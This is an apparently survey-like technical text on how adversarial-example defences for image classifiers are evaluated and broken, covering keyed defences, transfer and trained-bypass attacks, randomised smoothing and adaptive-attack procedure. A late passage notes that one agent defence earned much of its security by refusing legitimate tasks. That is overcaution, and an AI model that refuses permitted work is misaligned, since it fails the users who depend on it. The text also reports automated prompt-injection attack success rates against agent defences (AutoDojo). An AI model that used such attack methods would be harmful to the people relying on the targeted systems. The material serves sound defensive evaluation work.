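AAA, the dashed-line defence, Random Logit Scaling and gradient confusion all leave the predicted class unchanged, so an attacker can ignore the scores and use a label-only attack. This starts from an image that the model already gets wrong and moves it towards the original while keeping the answer wrong. According to Chen and colleagues, such attacks need thousands of queries, while score-based ones need dozens. The label-only option limits how much harder any of these defences can make an attack. An operator could get the same protection by returning only the label, but distorted scores still give users some information about the model's confidence.

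Attackers can also get around these defences by transferring attacks from a substitute model, which they can train on the labels the target returns. A defence that leaves every label correct does not corrupt this training data. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues, 2020) tested nine other defences, including BaRT, against attackers with substitute models. Seven of them improved security by less than 25% over an undefended network.

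Wu and colleagues tried two methods of copying their defended model, with a budget of 30 million queries. Adversarial examples made on the copies left the defended model with 85.20% accuracy under one method and 50.28% under the other, compared with 65.00% and 21.95% for the undefended model. The defence therefore made copying less effective but far from useless.

A white-box attacker can remove the part that alters the scores and attack the model behind it. If the defence never changes the predicted class, every adversarial example for the undefended model also fools the defended one, so their true robust accuracy is identical. The defence then protects only by making adversarial examples harder to find. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that AAA does not improve robustness in this setting, and they warn that it would still raise the accuracy measured by AutoAttack.

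## Security through obscurity, secret keys and public randomness

Security through obscurity is security that fails once the attacker learns how the defence works. The dashed-line defence comes close to this. Some researchers also apply the label to randomised defences, because these too hide something from the attacker. Whether the label fits depends on what the attacker doesn't know and whether they could find it out.

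### Kerckhoffs's principle

Auguste Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), listed six requirements for a military cipher. The second is that the system must not require secrecy, so that it can fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. He meant secrecy of the system's material parts, such as codebooks, tables and devices, not of the key. Too many people handle these parts for an army to keep them secret, and it risks losing some in every battle. The third requirement is that correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they like.

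Petitcolas writes in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* that, under the modern version of the principle, security must depend only on the choice of key, and everything else, including the algorithm, should be treated as public knowledge.

Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), turned the idea into the mathematical assumption that the enemy knows every transformation the cipher might apply and the probability of each, but not which one the sender chose. He called this "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because designers must expect an enemy to find out their system eventually. He treated a secret choice of cipher type as another part of the key, and assumed that the enemy could estimate the probability of each type.

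The white-box attacker, who knows the distribution of a defence's random draws but not the future draws, is much like Shannon's enemy.

### What survives publication

A useful test is to ask how much protection would remain if the defender published the design and the weights, and then any stored secrets as well. This separates five kinds of defence:

| What the defence relies on | Example | After publishing the design and weights | After publishing stored secrets too |
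|---|---|---|---|
| A secret design | Dashed-line defence | No protection | No protection |
| A fixed secret key | Shuffling pixels in a secret order | Protection remains if attackers can neither guess the key nor do without it | No protection until the defender changes the key |
| Fresh randomness from a public distribution | Drawing one of several models for each input | Protection remains if no single input fools most of the models | The same, because there is no stored secret |
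| Masked gradients in a public design | Staircase function | Little protection, before or after | The same |
| A certificate | Randomised smoothing | The full guarantee | The same |

A defence relies on obscurity in Kerckhoffs's sense only if its design is secret. Masking gradients involves no secret, and defences that do it fail because attackers can use another search method. Keyed defences nominally follow Kerckhoffs's principle by keeping the secret in the key rather than the design, but this doesn't guarantee that a particular design is secure.

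### Hard searches without secrets

Cryptography also relies on making the attacker's search hard, so a defence that does this isn't necessarily relying on obscurity. Kerckhoffs's first requirement was that a cipher should be unbreakable in practice, if not mathematically. Shannon likewise distinguished secrecy against an enemy with unlimited time from the work needed to solve a cipher. Forging a digital signature is infeasible even though anyone can look up how digital signatures work.

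The difference lies in the evidence that no better search exists. Garg and colleagues provide strong evidence for a classifier that rejects inputs without a valid signature. They define robustness as a game in which a challenger trains a classifier and draws a test input. The attacker can query the classifier and draw further examples, and wins by returning a nearby input that the classifier gets wrong without rejecting it. They prove that any efficient attacker who wins noticeably more often than the classifier's ordinary error rate could be used to forge signatures, which would break the signature scheme. The classifier contains no secret, because each input carries its own signature and the key for checking it.

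The same paper proves a converse. If efficient attackers do noticeably worse against some classifier than attackers with unlimited computing power, and a computer can generate the inputs efficiently, then some problems in NP, whose solutions a computer can check quickly, must be hard to solve on average. A designer who says that adversarial examples exist but nobody can compute them is therefore making the kind of claim that cryptographers make. None of the image defences described so far comes with a proof of this kind. The evidence for them is that certain attacks failed, often ones the designers chose themselves. Keeping a design secret weakens this evidence further, because outsiders can't test the design properly.

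A classifier can't always reject suspicious inputs. A car that reads traffic signs, for example, has to choose some label. For this case, Garg and colleagues constructed a task with two labels on which computationally efficient attackers almost never succeed, while attackers with unlimited computation can make the classifier wrong about half the time. But the task is artificial, with signatures built into the inputs. A signature also shows only that nobody has altered an input since it was signed. It would protect a photograph on its way from a trusted camera to the classifier, but it wouldn't reveal that someone had put a sticker on the sign before the photograph was taken.

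### Secret keys for image classifiers

Several research groups have tried to add a secret key to ordinary image classifiers. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) describes the basic approach. The defender transforms each image in a way that depends on the key and not on the training data, so attackers can't learn the transformation from the data. The paper recommends a key at least as unpredictable as the image, and notes that keeping the key secret may not be trivial.

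Taran and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the architecture and the training data but sees neither the key nor the internal signals of the running system. They hid the internal signals because an attacker who had them might replace the keyed part with a substitute. One version of their defence shuffles all the pixels of an image in 25 different secret orders, classifies each result and adds up the scores. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the shuffling nearly doubled the error rate without an attack, from 21% to 39.0%. Three versions of a standard attack had almost no further effect, with error rates between 39.0% and 39.8%.

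AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification*, scrambled images less severely. They divided each image into small blocks and shuffled the values inside every block in the same secret order. A block of 4 × 4 pixels in three colours has 48 values, so there are 48! ≈ 2²⁰³ possible keys. Their attacker knows the weights and everything else except the key. On CIFAR-10, the classifier had 91.55% accuracy without an attack. It kept 89.66% at ε = 8/255 under an adaptive attack that shuffled the image with a guessed key, ran PGD on the result and undid the shuffle. This attack was no stronger than plain PGD, which reduced accuracy to 89.17%.

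An attacker can't try all 2²⁰³ keys but doesn't need to find the right one, because an altered image that fools the classifier may work under many keys. For example, adding the same amount to all 48 values in a block makes the whole block brighter, and every possible shuffle leaves this change as it is. A CIFAR-10 image has 64 blocks, so there are 64 independent changes that reach the classifier in the same form whatever the key. These changes may not be enough to fool it, but they illustrate why the number of keys measures only how hard the key is to guess. In a similar example from Shannon, a cipher that replaces each letter with another has 26! ≈ 2⁸⁸ keys, yet about 50 letters of coded English usually leave only one plausible message.

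AprilPyone and Kiya's own results also suggest that robustness doesn't depend on the number of possible keys. Widening the blocks from 4 to 16 pixels raises that number from 2²⁰³ to more than 2⁶⁰⁰⁰, but PGD at ε = 32/255 made the classifier lose about 7.5% of its correct answers with the smaller blocks and 8.1% with the larger ones. The wider blocks also lowered accuracy on unattacked images from 91.55% to 73.51%.

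*Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) developed the defence further and tested more attacks. One used PGD with 30 different keys, and another attacked a substitute model the attacker had trained with their own key. All of these attacks still relied on guessed keys.

### An attack that needs no key

Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, found a way around the key. Their attacker has the classifier's weights and training data, but not the key. The attacker puts a new trainable component h in front of the classifier f, keeps f fixed, and trains h to minimise

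the average of L( f(h(x)), y ) over the training images

The component h learns to turn ordinary images into inputs that f can recognise, so it replaces the secret transformation without having to imitate it. The attacker then runs PGD on f(h(x)) and uses the altered images against the real defence.

Against block-wise shuffling, this attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 96.98% to zero at ε = 8/255. It also reduced accuracy to zero for changes with a Euclidean length of up to 0.5, where the other attacks allowed by the threat model had left it at 69%. Taran and colleagues tried to prevent this kind of substitution by hiding the system's internal signals.

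The same paper proposes a keyed defence, LINAC, that is harder to bypass. For each image, LINAC briefly trains a tiny network to predict the colour of a pixel from its position. It then gives the classifier the tiny network's internal signals instead of the image. A secret 64-bit number determines the tiny network's starting weights and the order in which it sees the pixels. Rusu and colleagues tried 100,000 random keys, and none gave more than 57% accuracy, compared with 93% for the correct one. Other attacks did much better than guessing:

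| Source of the adversarial examples (ε = 8/255) | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Undefended classifier | 81.91% |
| Ten copies of the defence with the attacker's own keys | 75.64% |
| Ten modified copies that are easier to differentiate | 51.17% |
| One adversarially trained classifier | 39.20% |
| All substitute models together | 37.04% |
| Trained bypass of the key | 35.32% |

The adversarially trained classifier is the most striking case, because an attacker can use it without knowing anything about LINAC. Rusu and colleagues did not claim that LINAC is robust. The 35.32% is an upper bound, and is already lower than what ordinary adversarial training achieves on CIFAR-10 without a secret.

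### Hiding some of the weights as well

In *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings*, MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023) acknowledge that adaptive attacks can bypass the earlier keyed defence, so they keep the network's first and last layers secret along with the key. They start from a public network for ImageNet and retrain only these two layers, using images shuffled in blocks of 7 × 7 pixels. The defender can also prepare several keys, each with its own pair of layers, and draw one at random for each input.

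The shuffle itself adds nothing to this design. The network's first layer takes weighted sums of the values in each 7 × 7 patch, and the patches coincide with the shuffled blocks. If b is the list of values in a block, P the shuffle and W the weights, then

W(Pb) = (WP)b

so shuffling the values has the same effect as reordering the weights. The defended model is therefore an ordinary network with a secret first and last layer. An attacker can train replacements for those layers without ever guessing P.

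MaungMaung and colleagues' adaptive attack used the attacker's own copies of the defence, each with a different key. With one copy, it succeeded on 8.46% of 1,000 images that the defended model had classified correctly. The rate rose to 10.93% with three copies and 14.77% with five, with no sign of levelling off. Training another copy takes only one pass through the training data.

The network with the keyed defence kept 64.7% accuracy under examples made against the public network, compared with 59.6% for the best adversarially trained model in the comparison. But the adversarially trained model faces attackers who know all its weights. Without an attack, accuracy was about 72% with the keyed defence and 80% for the original network.

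A query attack would be a more demanding test. In MaungMaung and colleagues' scenario, the classifier runs behind a service that anyone can use. An attacker doesn't need the key to query it, because the service applies the key to every image. MaungMaung and colleagues report no query attack, and Rusu and colleagues' threat model doesn't allow queries to the defended classifier.

### Different models on different devices

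In *What's in the box?!*, the defender keeps secret which model the target is running. The defender trains three to eight models for the same task and deploys them separately, so each device might run a different one. To make examples crafted against one model rarely work on the others, the training penalises any step along one model's gradient that raises another model's loss. Penalising only the angle between gradients helped less when there were more than two models. If attackers often succeed against one model, the defender can release a different one.

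The paper considers three attackers. The first doesn't know that the models differ. The second knows but has only one model, so it looks for examples that are likely to transfer. The third has several models and attacks them together.

The secret is very small in Shannon's terms. If all eight models become public, the attacker is uncertain only about which one a device uses, which amounts to three bits. An attacker who can break each model separately can prepare eight altered images, try them in turn and succeed by the eighth attempt. Collecting all eight models isn't hard either. If each device receives one of them with equal probability, an attacker would need to buy about 22 devices on average.

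The approach can still limit the damage from an attacker who gets only one attempt per device. If examples transfer poorly between models, an attack made on one model works on about an eighth of the devices instead of all of them.

### Whether randomness is obscurity

In their survey *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) class randomised outputs as security by obscurity, along with measures such as hiding the training data and denying access to the classifier, because all of these withhold information from an attacker who probes the system. They call it an open question how much harder randomisation makes it to train a substitute model.

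Others treat fresh randomness as a legitimate part of a public design. Under the usual definition, a white-box attacker does not know future random draws. Pinot and colleagues use game theory to treat a random choice of classifier as an ordinary mixed strategy. A rock-paper-scissors player, for example, can announce that they choose each move with probability one third without giving the opponent an advantage.

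Specifying what the randomness protects resolves much of this disagreement. Biggio and Roli are concerned with noise that gives the attacker imperfect feedback, as in Random Logit Scaling. Such noise hides the scores of one fixed classifier, and an attacker who obtains the weights can ignore it. When a defence randomly draws a new model for each input, the draw determines the answer, and an attacker with every model's weights may still not know which model will respond. This defence doesn't rely on obscurity, but it is weak if one input fools most of the models.

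Fidel, Bitton and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness via Stochastic Regularization of Neural Activation Sensitivity*, use the term much more broadly, counting any defence that fails against adaptive attacks as security by obscurity. This puts masked gradients in the same category as secret designs. Publishing the code exposes a secret design, but testers need another method of search to find masked gradients.

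Fidel and colleagues' own defence has no secret parts, but it could mislead a gradient attack in the same way as the staircase function. It trains a network so that small random changes to an image barely affect the network's internal signals. The researchers expect this to bring the gradients of the loss close to zero. They also added a second penalty to move the decision boundary away from the training images, and tested the resulting network with an attack that doesn't use gradients.

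A fixed public rule can't surprise an attacker. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (Etim, Erol and Szefer, 2026) gives an example from computer hardware. The attacker shares a reconfigurable chip with the victim and measures its power consumption to work out what image the victim's network is processing, without altering the image. The power consumption depends partly on how many ones each pixel value has in binary, so the defence replaces each value with a similar value that has a different number of ones. For example, 127 has seven ones and 128 has one.

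The replacement rule is the same for every image, and anyone can reconstruct it. At the largest change the researchers allowed, attackers who retrained their models on the changed images regained accuracy. The defence also reduced the accuracy of the victim's own network more than it reduced the attacker's. Etim and colleagues call it a preliminary obfuscation and conclude that robust defences will need transformations that are random or depend on the input. They didn't test such transformations, and the results for BaRT suggest that randomness alone may not be enough.

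### The randomised smoothing certificate

Randomised smoothing classifies an image by majority vote over noisy copies of it, and offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on how the attacker searches. Let σ be the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise, and p the probability that the underlying classifier assigns the winning class to a noisy copy.

Suppose an attacker moves the image by a Euclidean distance r. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and some copies leave the region where the classifier chooses the original class. The more of the cloud that can leave, the better for the attacker. For a given p, the worst possible region has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move. That boundary is Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the original image, where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. The attacker's move covers r/σ of these, so the probability of the original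 class is still at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ )

The original class wins the vote as long as this is above one half, which is the case whenever

r < σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, so the certified radius is 0.64. If the attacker moves the image by 0.5, the original class still has a probability of at least 61%. Because the calculation assumes the worst possible region, it holds for any classifier and any attacker, including one who knows the weights and the noise distribution and has unlimited computing power. (The guarantee does require noise that the attacker can't predict.)

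A radius of 0.64 is small, however. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the certificate covers all changes of up to about 2.9/255 per value. At the usual limit of 8/255, the Euclidean distance can reach 1.74. Certifying that distance with σ = 0.5 requires p to be at least 0.99975. The defender can only estimate p by sampling, and even if the model assigns every noisy copy to the same class, the defender needs about 27,500 copies to establish that bound with 99.9% confidence.

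The guarantee also means only that the answer won't change, so it doesn't help if the original answer was wrong. Garg and colleagues point out that existing certificates don't rule out attacks completely, because a change larger than the certified radius can fool the classifier while the image looks the same to a person. They suggest developing certificates that hold only against attackers with limited computing power, which might give better bounds for existing defences.

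### When obscurity buys time

Kerckhoffs had already answered the argument that a delay is good enough. Some experts of his time held that wartime orders need to stay secret for only three or four hours, so a cipher that takes that long to break is sufficient, particularly if the key can change. He replied that some messages, such as reports from a besieged town, matter for much longer. Once the enemy has broken one message, they can immediately read every later message in the same key. He also doubted that an army could count on changing its keys at will during a long campaign.

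His objections suggest that obscurity can help against adversarial examples only if the attack loses its value quickly and the defender can change the secret faster than attackers can learn it.

Spam filtering comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. Biggio and Roli describe how spammers began putting text inside images in 2005 to get past text filters. Developers responded with signatures of known spam images and software that reads text in images. Spammers then added noise to the images, and developers turned to classifiers trained on visual features. Each measure worked for a while. Biggio and Roli note that in some applications, reacting to past attacks can be more convenient and effective than relying only on measures against future ones. Reacting involves detecting new attacks early and retraining the classifier often.

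Keyed image defences vary in how quickly the defender can replace the key. AprilPyone and Kiya trained their classifier for 160 passes through the data, and a new key means training it again. MaungMaung and colleagues retrain only two layers, in one pass. An attacker who uses a trained bypass must train another one for each new key, so changing the key often can make that attack more work. Changing the key doesn't help against attacks that don't depend on it, such as the one that used examples from an adversarially trained classifier to reduce LINAC's accuracy to 39%.

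## Testing the claim with adaptive attacks

Almost every defence described so far withstood the attacks that its designers ran, but this can be weak evidence of robustness. In 2020, Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini and two colleagues used well-known techniques to defeat all thirteen defences they chose for *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. The defences came from leading machine-learning conferences, and most had already faced attacks that their designers considered adaptive. They report that almost no new defences faced adaptive attacks in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. But many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without considering what their own defence required.

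### The procedure

An evaluator can test a layered defence in the following order.

| Step | Reason | Sign that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the threat model | Results under different limits aren't comparable | Altered inputs exceed ε |
| State whether the defence removes adversarial examples or makes them costlier to find | The two claims need different evidence | A higher robust accuracy rests only on a slow search |
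| Attack each component alone | This gives the baseline that the layers must beat | The whole is easier to attack than its best component |
| Find the component that carries the defence | The attack can concentrate on it | Removing a step that never changes the answer destroys the robustness |
| Write one loss for the whole defence | The attack should aim at what counts as success | The loss rises but the success rate doesn't |
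| Check the gradients | PGD needs a useful direction | The loss jumps about instead of rising |
| Raise the steps, draws and restarts until results stop changing | An unfinished search looks like robustness | Accuracy is still falling at the largest budget |
| Take the worst attack for each input | A real attacker can choose among attacks | Some single attack leaves less accuracy than the headline figure |
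| Report the computation | Readers can then judge how hard the attack tried | Different defences faced different budgets |

The second step determines what the later results mean. If the layers remove adversarial examples, accuracy under attack should level off above the best component's accuracy, however much effort the attacker makes. If the layers only slow the search for those examples, accuracy should eventually fall to the best component's level, and the useful result is how much extra effort the attack takes. Designers who don't say which outcome they expect can count any failed attack as a success.

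A badly chosen threat model can make a defence's claim implausible before anyone attacks it. One of the thirteen defences was meant to withstand changes to a limited number of pixels, and its designers reported over 75% accuracy on handwritten digits with 55 pixels changed. Earlier research had found that changing 25 pixels can alter which digit people see. Tramèr and colleagues computed gradients through the whole defence and fooled it by changing a median of 14.8 pixels, about as many as for an undefended model.

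### Finding the component that carries the defence

Complex defences often depend on one or two of their parts. One of the thirteen passed each image through three networks, repeated the calculation with random draws, and combined four scores for every class. It also rejected images with unusual class probabilities. The designers' attacks had failed to reduce its accuracy to zero, even when allowed to change the images by an unreasonably large amount.

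Tramèr and colleagues compared the four scores and found that only one differed much between classes. Attacking that score alone lowered accuracy below 5%. An even simpler attack worked on colour photographs. The defence first used an ordinary network to turn each image into a list of features, and its later components used only that list. The researchers altered an image until its features matched those of a real image from another class. This succeeded every time, because the later components received roughly the same input as they would for a genuine image. Layers that all rely on the output of one earlier stage can fail together when that stage fails.

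Removing components one at a time can also reveal masking. Another defence trained many classifiers to answer yes-or-no questions, and their answers together formed a code for the class. Its software took the logarithm of an exponential, which leaves a number unchanged in theory but makes the gradient numerically unstable. Removing this step and changing the loss reduced accuracy under attack from a reported 57% to below 20%. The attackers then targeted each wrong class in turn, restarted five times and kept any success along the way, which reduced accuracy to below 5%.

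Such experiments can show whether diversity among the layers contributes to robustness. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) compared ensembles built from different types of image transformation in this way and concluded that the ensembles were less robust than expected.

### A loss that measures success

Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. The average loss of a randomised ensemble isn't consistent, because the input that maximises it may fool none of the models. The ARC attack addresses this problem.

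Detectors create a similar problem. One of the thirteen defences added noise to each image and raised an alarm if the class scores shifted too much. PGD makes the model abnormally confident in the wrong class, and noise sharply reduces that confidence. Attacks that look for the smallest successful change instead stop so close to the decision boundary that noise often changes the predicted class. The detector could recognise both patterns. The designers had also tested PGD averaged over the noise, but it still optimised for extreme confidence, so it rarely evaded the detector.

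Tramèr and colleagues instead picked an ordinary image from another class and tried to reproduce its class scores. The detector caught 17% of the resulting images, compared with the 71.4% its designers reported. When the attackers also averaged this objective over the noise, the detector caught none.

Adding more tests to the detector made it weaker. A version with ten sources of noise caught only 10% of the images that matched another image's scores. Each added test is another chance of a false alarm on an ordinary image, so the designers had to make each test less strict to keep the overall false-alarm rate constant.

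### Gradients, steps and restarts

A gradient that is correct at one point can be useless slightly further away. K-Winners-Take-All, the defence on which the grid sweep found examples that PGD had missed, has a loss made of tiny plateaus. Changing the image by less than 0.1% can move it to another plateau with a quite different loss. The gradient gives only the slope of the current plateau, but PGD needs a direction in which the loss rises across many plateaus.

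Tramèr and colleagues therefore averaged the slope over 20,000 random points around the image at each of the attack's 100 steps. This lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained version from a reported 50.0% to 0.16%. Like thermometer encoding, the defence had made adversarial training less effective. The attack needed two million gradients per image, so an evaluator with little compute would have missed the weakness. A gradient check should cover distances similar to those the attack will move the image, not just infinitesimal steps.

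Even with good gradients, an attack may stop too soon. The original evaluation of one ensemble, whose models were trained to disagree about the wrong classes, used PGD with 10 steps of ε/10 each, which can move a pixel by at most ε. But PGD starts from a random point within the limit, so a pixel can start up to 2ε from the edge it needs to reach. About half the pixels therefore start too far away to reach that edge. This may explain why, as Tramèr and colleagues noticed, a version that started from the original image tended to do better.

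Combining attacks can matter as much as strengthening them. Two attacks that each fool the model on 40% of images might together leave it with 60% accuracy if they succeed on the same images, or 20% if they succeed on different ones. For a randomised defence, the evaluator should choose the best altered image using one set of the defence's random draws and score it on another. Otherwise, with enough candidates, some will seem to succeed by luck.

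### Three warning signs

A white-box attacker can run any attack available to someone with less information. If a query attack or a transferred example does better than gradient descent, the gradient attack has missed adversarial examples. If gradient descent does better, the evidence is weaker, because both attacks may be failing. Tramèr and colleagues point out that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. Such attacks can disprove a claim of 80% robust accuracy, but usually not one of 40%.

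A second sign is an adaptive attack that does no better than the attack it replaced. The defence may be robust, but often the attack was poorly adapted to it. *APEX* (2026), which describes a defence for AI agents that use software tools, reports an automated adaptive attack that hardly improved on the original attacks in one setting. The researchers left this setting out of their reported stress tests because the attack put little extra pressure on the defence, and they noted that the result applied only to that attack and model. Reporting the failure was useful because readers would otherwise not know that the setting still lacks a strong test.

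The same evaluation shows why researchers should measure ordinary performance during an attack. A competing defence let through fewer adaptive attacks but also completed fewer legitimate tasks, so much of its apparent security came from refusing to act.

The third sign is accuracy that stays high at a very large ε. An attacker with ε = 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier then gives every image the same answer, so with ten equally common classes it can be right on at most a tenth of them. Yet the defence based on codes reported nearly 40% accuracy at this limit. Its designers argued that the decline in accuracy as ε grew was evidence against gradient masking, but a decline isn't enough unless accuracy falls to the level of guessing.

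### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, combined several components in one image classifier:

- The network receives the image at four resolutions at once. Each copy has its own random noise, shift, and change of contrast and colour.
- A small classifier makes a prediction from each of the network's layers. The researchers had found that an attack on the final layer barely affected predictions from the early and middle ones.
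- A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions so that no single layer can dominate.
- The strongest version combines three such models.

The table shows the accuracy that the defence kept when it was attacked at ε = 8/255 with the version of AutoAttack that averages over random draws.

| Components | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Several resolutions | 41.4% | 25.0% |
| Several resolutions and CrossMax across layers | 53.1% | 46.3% |
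| Three such models combined | 71.9% | 48.2% |
| Three models with light adversarial training | 78.1% | 51.3% |

The best models on RobustBench at the time scored 73.7% and 42.7%. But the CIFAR-10 figures come from only 128 images, so the 71.9% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

The result also depends on what counts as a successful attack. AutoAttack's running count put the robust accuracy of the multi-resolution network alone at 21.9% on CIFAR-10, about half the reported 41.4%. The higher figure apparently comes from sending the finished images through the network again with fresh random draws, so an image that succeeded once by luck no longer counts. This is reasonable if the attacker has one attempt, but it overstates robustness if the attacker can retry.

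CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores. Then, for each class, it subtracts the highest of the layers' results from all of them. Finally, it takes the median result for each class, or the third-highest when it combines layers of one network.

Suppose three layers score an image (4, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 1) for "cat" and "dog". After the two subtractions, the cat scores are 0, 0 and 0, and the dog scores are −3, −1 and 0. The medians are 0 and −1, so the answer is "cat". If an attacker raises the first layer's dog score to 12, a plain average of the original scores gives "dog", but the CrossMax medians stay the same.

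The same rule gives PGD poor directions. In this example, a small change to the first layer's dog score has no effect. Raising the third layer's dog score lowers the combined dog score, so an attacker following the gradient would lower that layer's dog score. Raising the second layer's dog score from 1 to 2 produces a tie, but raising it to 3 restores the original lead for "cat". An attacker could avoid these reversals by computing gradients through a plain average of the layers and using CrossMax only to check the answer.

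As another argument for the defence, Fort and Lakshminarayanan noted that attacks on it produced changes people could recognise as features of the target class, whereas the changes produced by attacks on ordinary networks look like noise. They proposed that a model will also be robust if attacks on it produce recognisable changes.

In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) tested a public version of the defence whose reported accuracy was 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. They found that its randomness and way of combining predictions caused severe gradient masking, which recognisable changes to the image had not ruled out. In their first results, the defence's accuracy was near zero.

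*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025), however, describes an error in the first results. The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds. Each round should have limited the change relative to the original image, but the code measured it from the output of the previous round. The total change grew from 8/255 after one round to about 30.5/255 after four, and could reach 160/255. Zhang and co-author Tramèr acknowledged the mistake. Comparing the final image with the original before counting a success would have caught it.

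With the limit enforced, Zhang and colleagues still reduced accuracy to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100. Ordinary adversarial training keeps about 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at nearly the same limit, so the public version is much less robust.

Fort attacked a stronger version that combines all 54 layers of a larger network and reported a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. The two CIFAR-100 figures come from different models, so they don't conflict. Neither test covered the combination of three models that gave the original 71.9%.

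Fort also questions whether every successful attack within 8/255 is a mistake by the model. At a lecture, he showed two altered images with a short list of possible answers, and the audience tended to choose the same wrong class as the model. Two images are weak evidence, but if changes of this size can alter what people see, part of the measured failure rate comes from the threat model, which allows such changes.

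### Reading the diagnostics of a 2026 defence

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, published in September 2026 by Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, describes a defence built from oscillators, small rotating vectors that pull their neighbours towards a common direction. They start in random positions for each image. The network learns to predict one view of an image from another before it learns the labels. Training used no adversarial examples, and the paper reports an unusually wide range of tests. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Each gradient count is the product of steps, draws and restarts, with AutoAttack assumed to run its usual 100 steps in each of two attacks.

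| Attack | Gradients from the defended model, per image | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 86.8% |
| Square | 0 | 81.8% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 250 | 79.8% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 2,500 | 76.1% |
| AutoAttack with 20 draws per step | 4,000 | 76.6% |
| PGD on an ordinary ResNet-50, then transfer | 0 | 70.6% |

Habibi and colleagues note that Square did worse than AutoAttack, as expected if the gradients were informative. This result rules out only the cases of gradient masking in which Square would have done better. The random starting positions make the scores noisy, which may have weakened Square too.

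The PGD results show that the gradients contain some useful information, because more steps fooled more images. Accuracy fell by 1.9 points between 10 and 20 steps, and by only 0.4 between 50 and 100. On their own, these results suggest that the search had nearly finished and that the true accuracy under attack was about 76%.

The transfer result shows that PGD levelled off because it had stopped finding adversarial examples, even though more existed. An attacker who used nothing from the defended model left 70.6% accuracy, six points below AutoAttack. The same happened under a Euclidean distance limit, where transferred examples left 78.5% accuracy and PGD left 82.1%. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that AutoAttack did not give the worst case and that stronger attacks may lower the accuracy further. The accuracy should therefore be reported as at most 70.6% instead of 76.6%, and taking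 the worst attack for each image would probably lower it further.

Tests of the separate components support the same conclusion. With the oscillators but without predictive training, accuracy was 65.0% under AutoAttack and 67.1% under transfer attacks. It is normal for accuracy to be lower under AutoAttack. Adding predictive training raised accuracy by 11.6 points under AutoAttack, but by only 3.5 under transfer attacks and 1.8 without an attack. Transfer attacks are a rough measure, but this pattern suggests that much of the gain from predictive training comes from making AutoAttack less effective.

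An attacker could build a better transfer attack by making adversarial examples on the network with four-dimensional oscillators and trying them on the two-dimensional version. Changing the oscillators from two dimensions to four raised ordinary accuracy to 92.1% but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack to 0.03%. Tramèr and colleagues note that transfer works best from a close copy of the target that is easier to attack, and the four-dimensional network resembles the target much more than a ResNet-50 does.

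### What a failed attack is worth

Anyone can easily verify a successful attack by checking that the altered input is within the limit and that the model gets it wrong. If an attack fails, this shows only that one search found nothing, and how much that should raise confidence in the defence depends on how often the same search succeeds against weak defences.

Suppose one new defence in ten is as robust as its designers report. If an attack breaks 40% of the others, its failure against a new defence raises the probability that the defence is robust from 10% to only 16%. If the attack breaks 95% of the others, the probability rises to 69%. Evaluators can roughly estimate this rate by running the attack on similar defences with known weaknesses. If it fails there too, its failure against the new defence is only weak evidence that the defence is robust.

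The choice of attack can change which defence looks better. *AutoDojo* (2026) compared its automated prompt-injection attack with four earlier ones, giving each attack the same number of runs against the target. The table gives the success rates.

| Defence | Best earlier attack | AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1% | 52.4% |
| DataFilter | 5.7% | 33.4% |
| PIGuard | 18.1% | 28.0% |
| Progent | 5.1% | 7.7% |

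DataFilter looked about three times as good as PIGuard under the earlier attacks, but was worse than PIGuard under the stronger one. The earlier attacks also made the undefended system look much safer than it was, so even the baseline depends on the attack.

### Plotting success against spending

An evaluator should plot how the share of inputs on which an attacker succeeds grows with the attacker's budget, because a single success rate doesn't show how much effort the attack took. The budget can be measured in gradient computations, queries or money, and should be on a logarithmic scale. The plot should have one curve for the undefended model, one for the best single component and one for the full defence, using the best attack known at each budget.

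If the layers make every attack take ten times as much effort, their curve has the same shape as the component's but is shifted along the effort axis by a factor of ten. If they remove adversarial examples, their curve levels off lower. A curve can also level off because the attack gets stuck, as PGD did against the oscillator network. On that defence's curve, the transfer attack beats all the others without using gradients from the defended model.

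Work that an attacker does only once, such as training a substitute model, should be reported separately from the work done for each image, because the model can be reused for any number of images. Adding the one-time work to each image's total would overstate the protection against an attacker with many targets, and leaving it out would understate the protection against an attacker with one.

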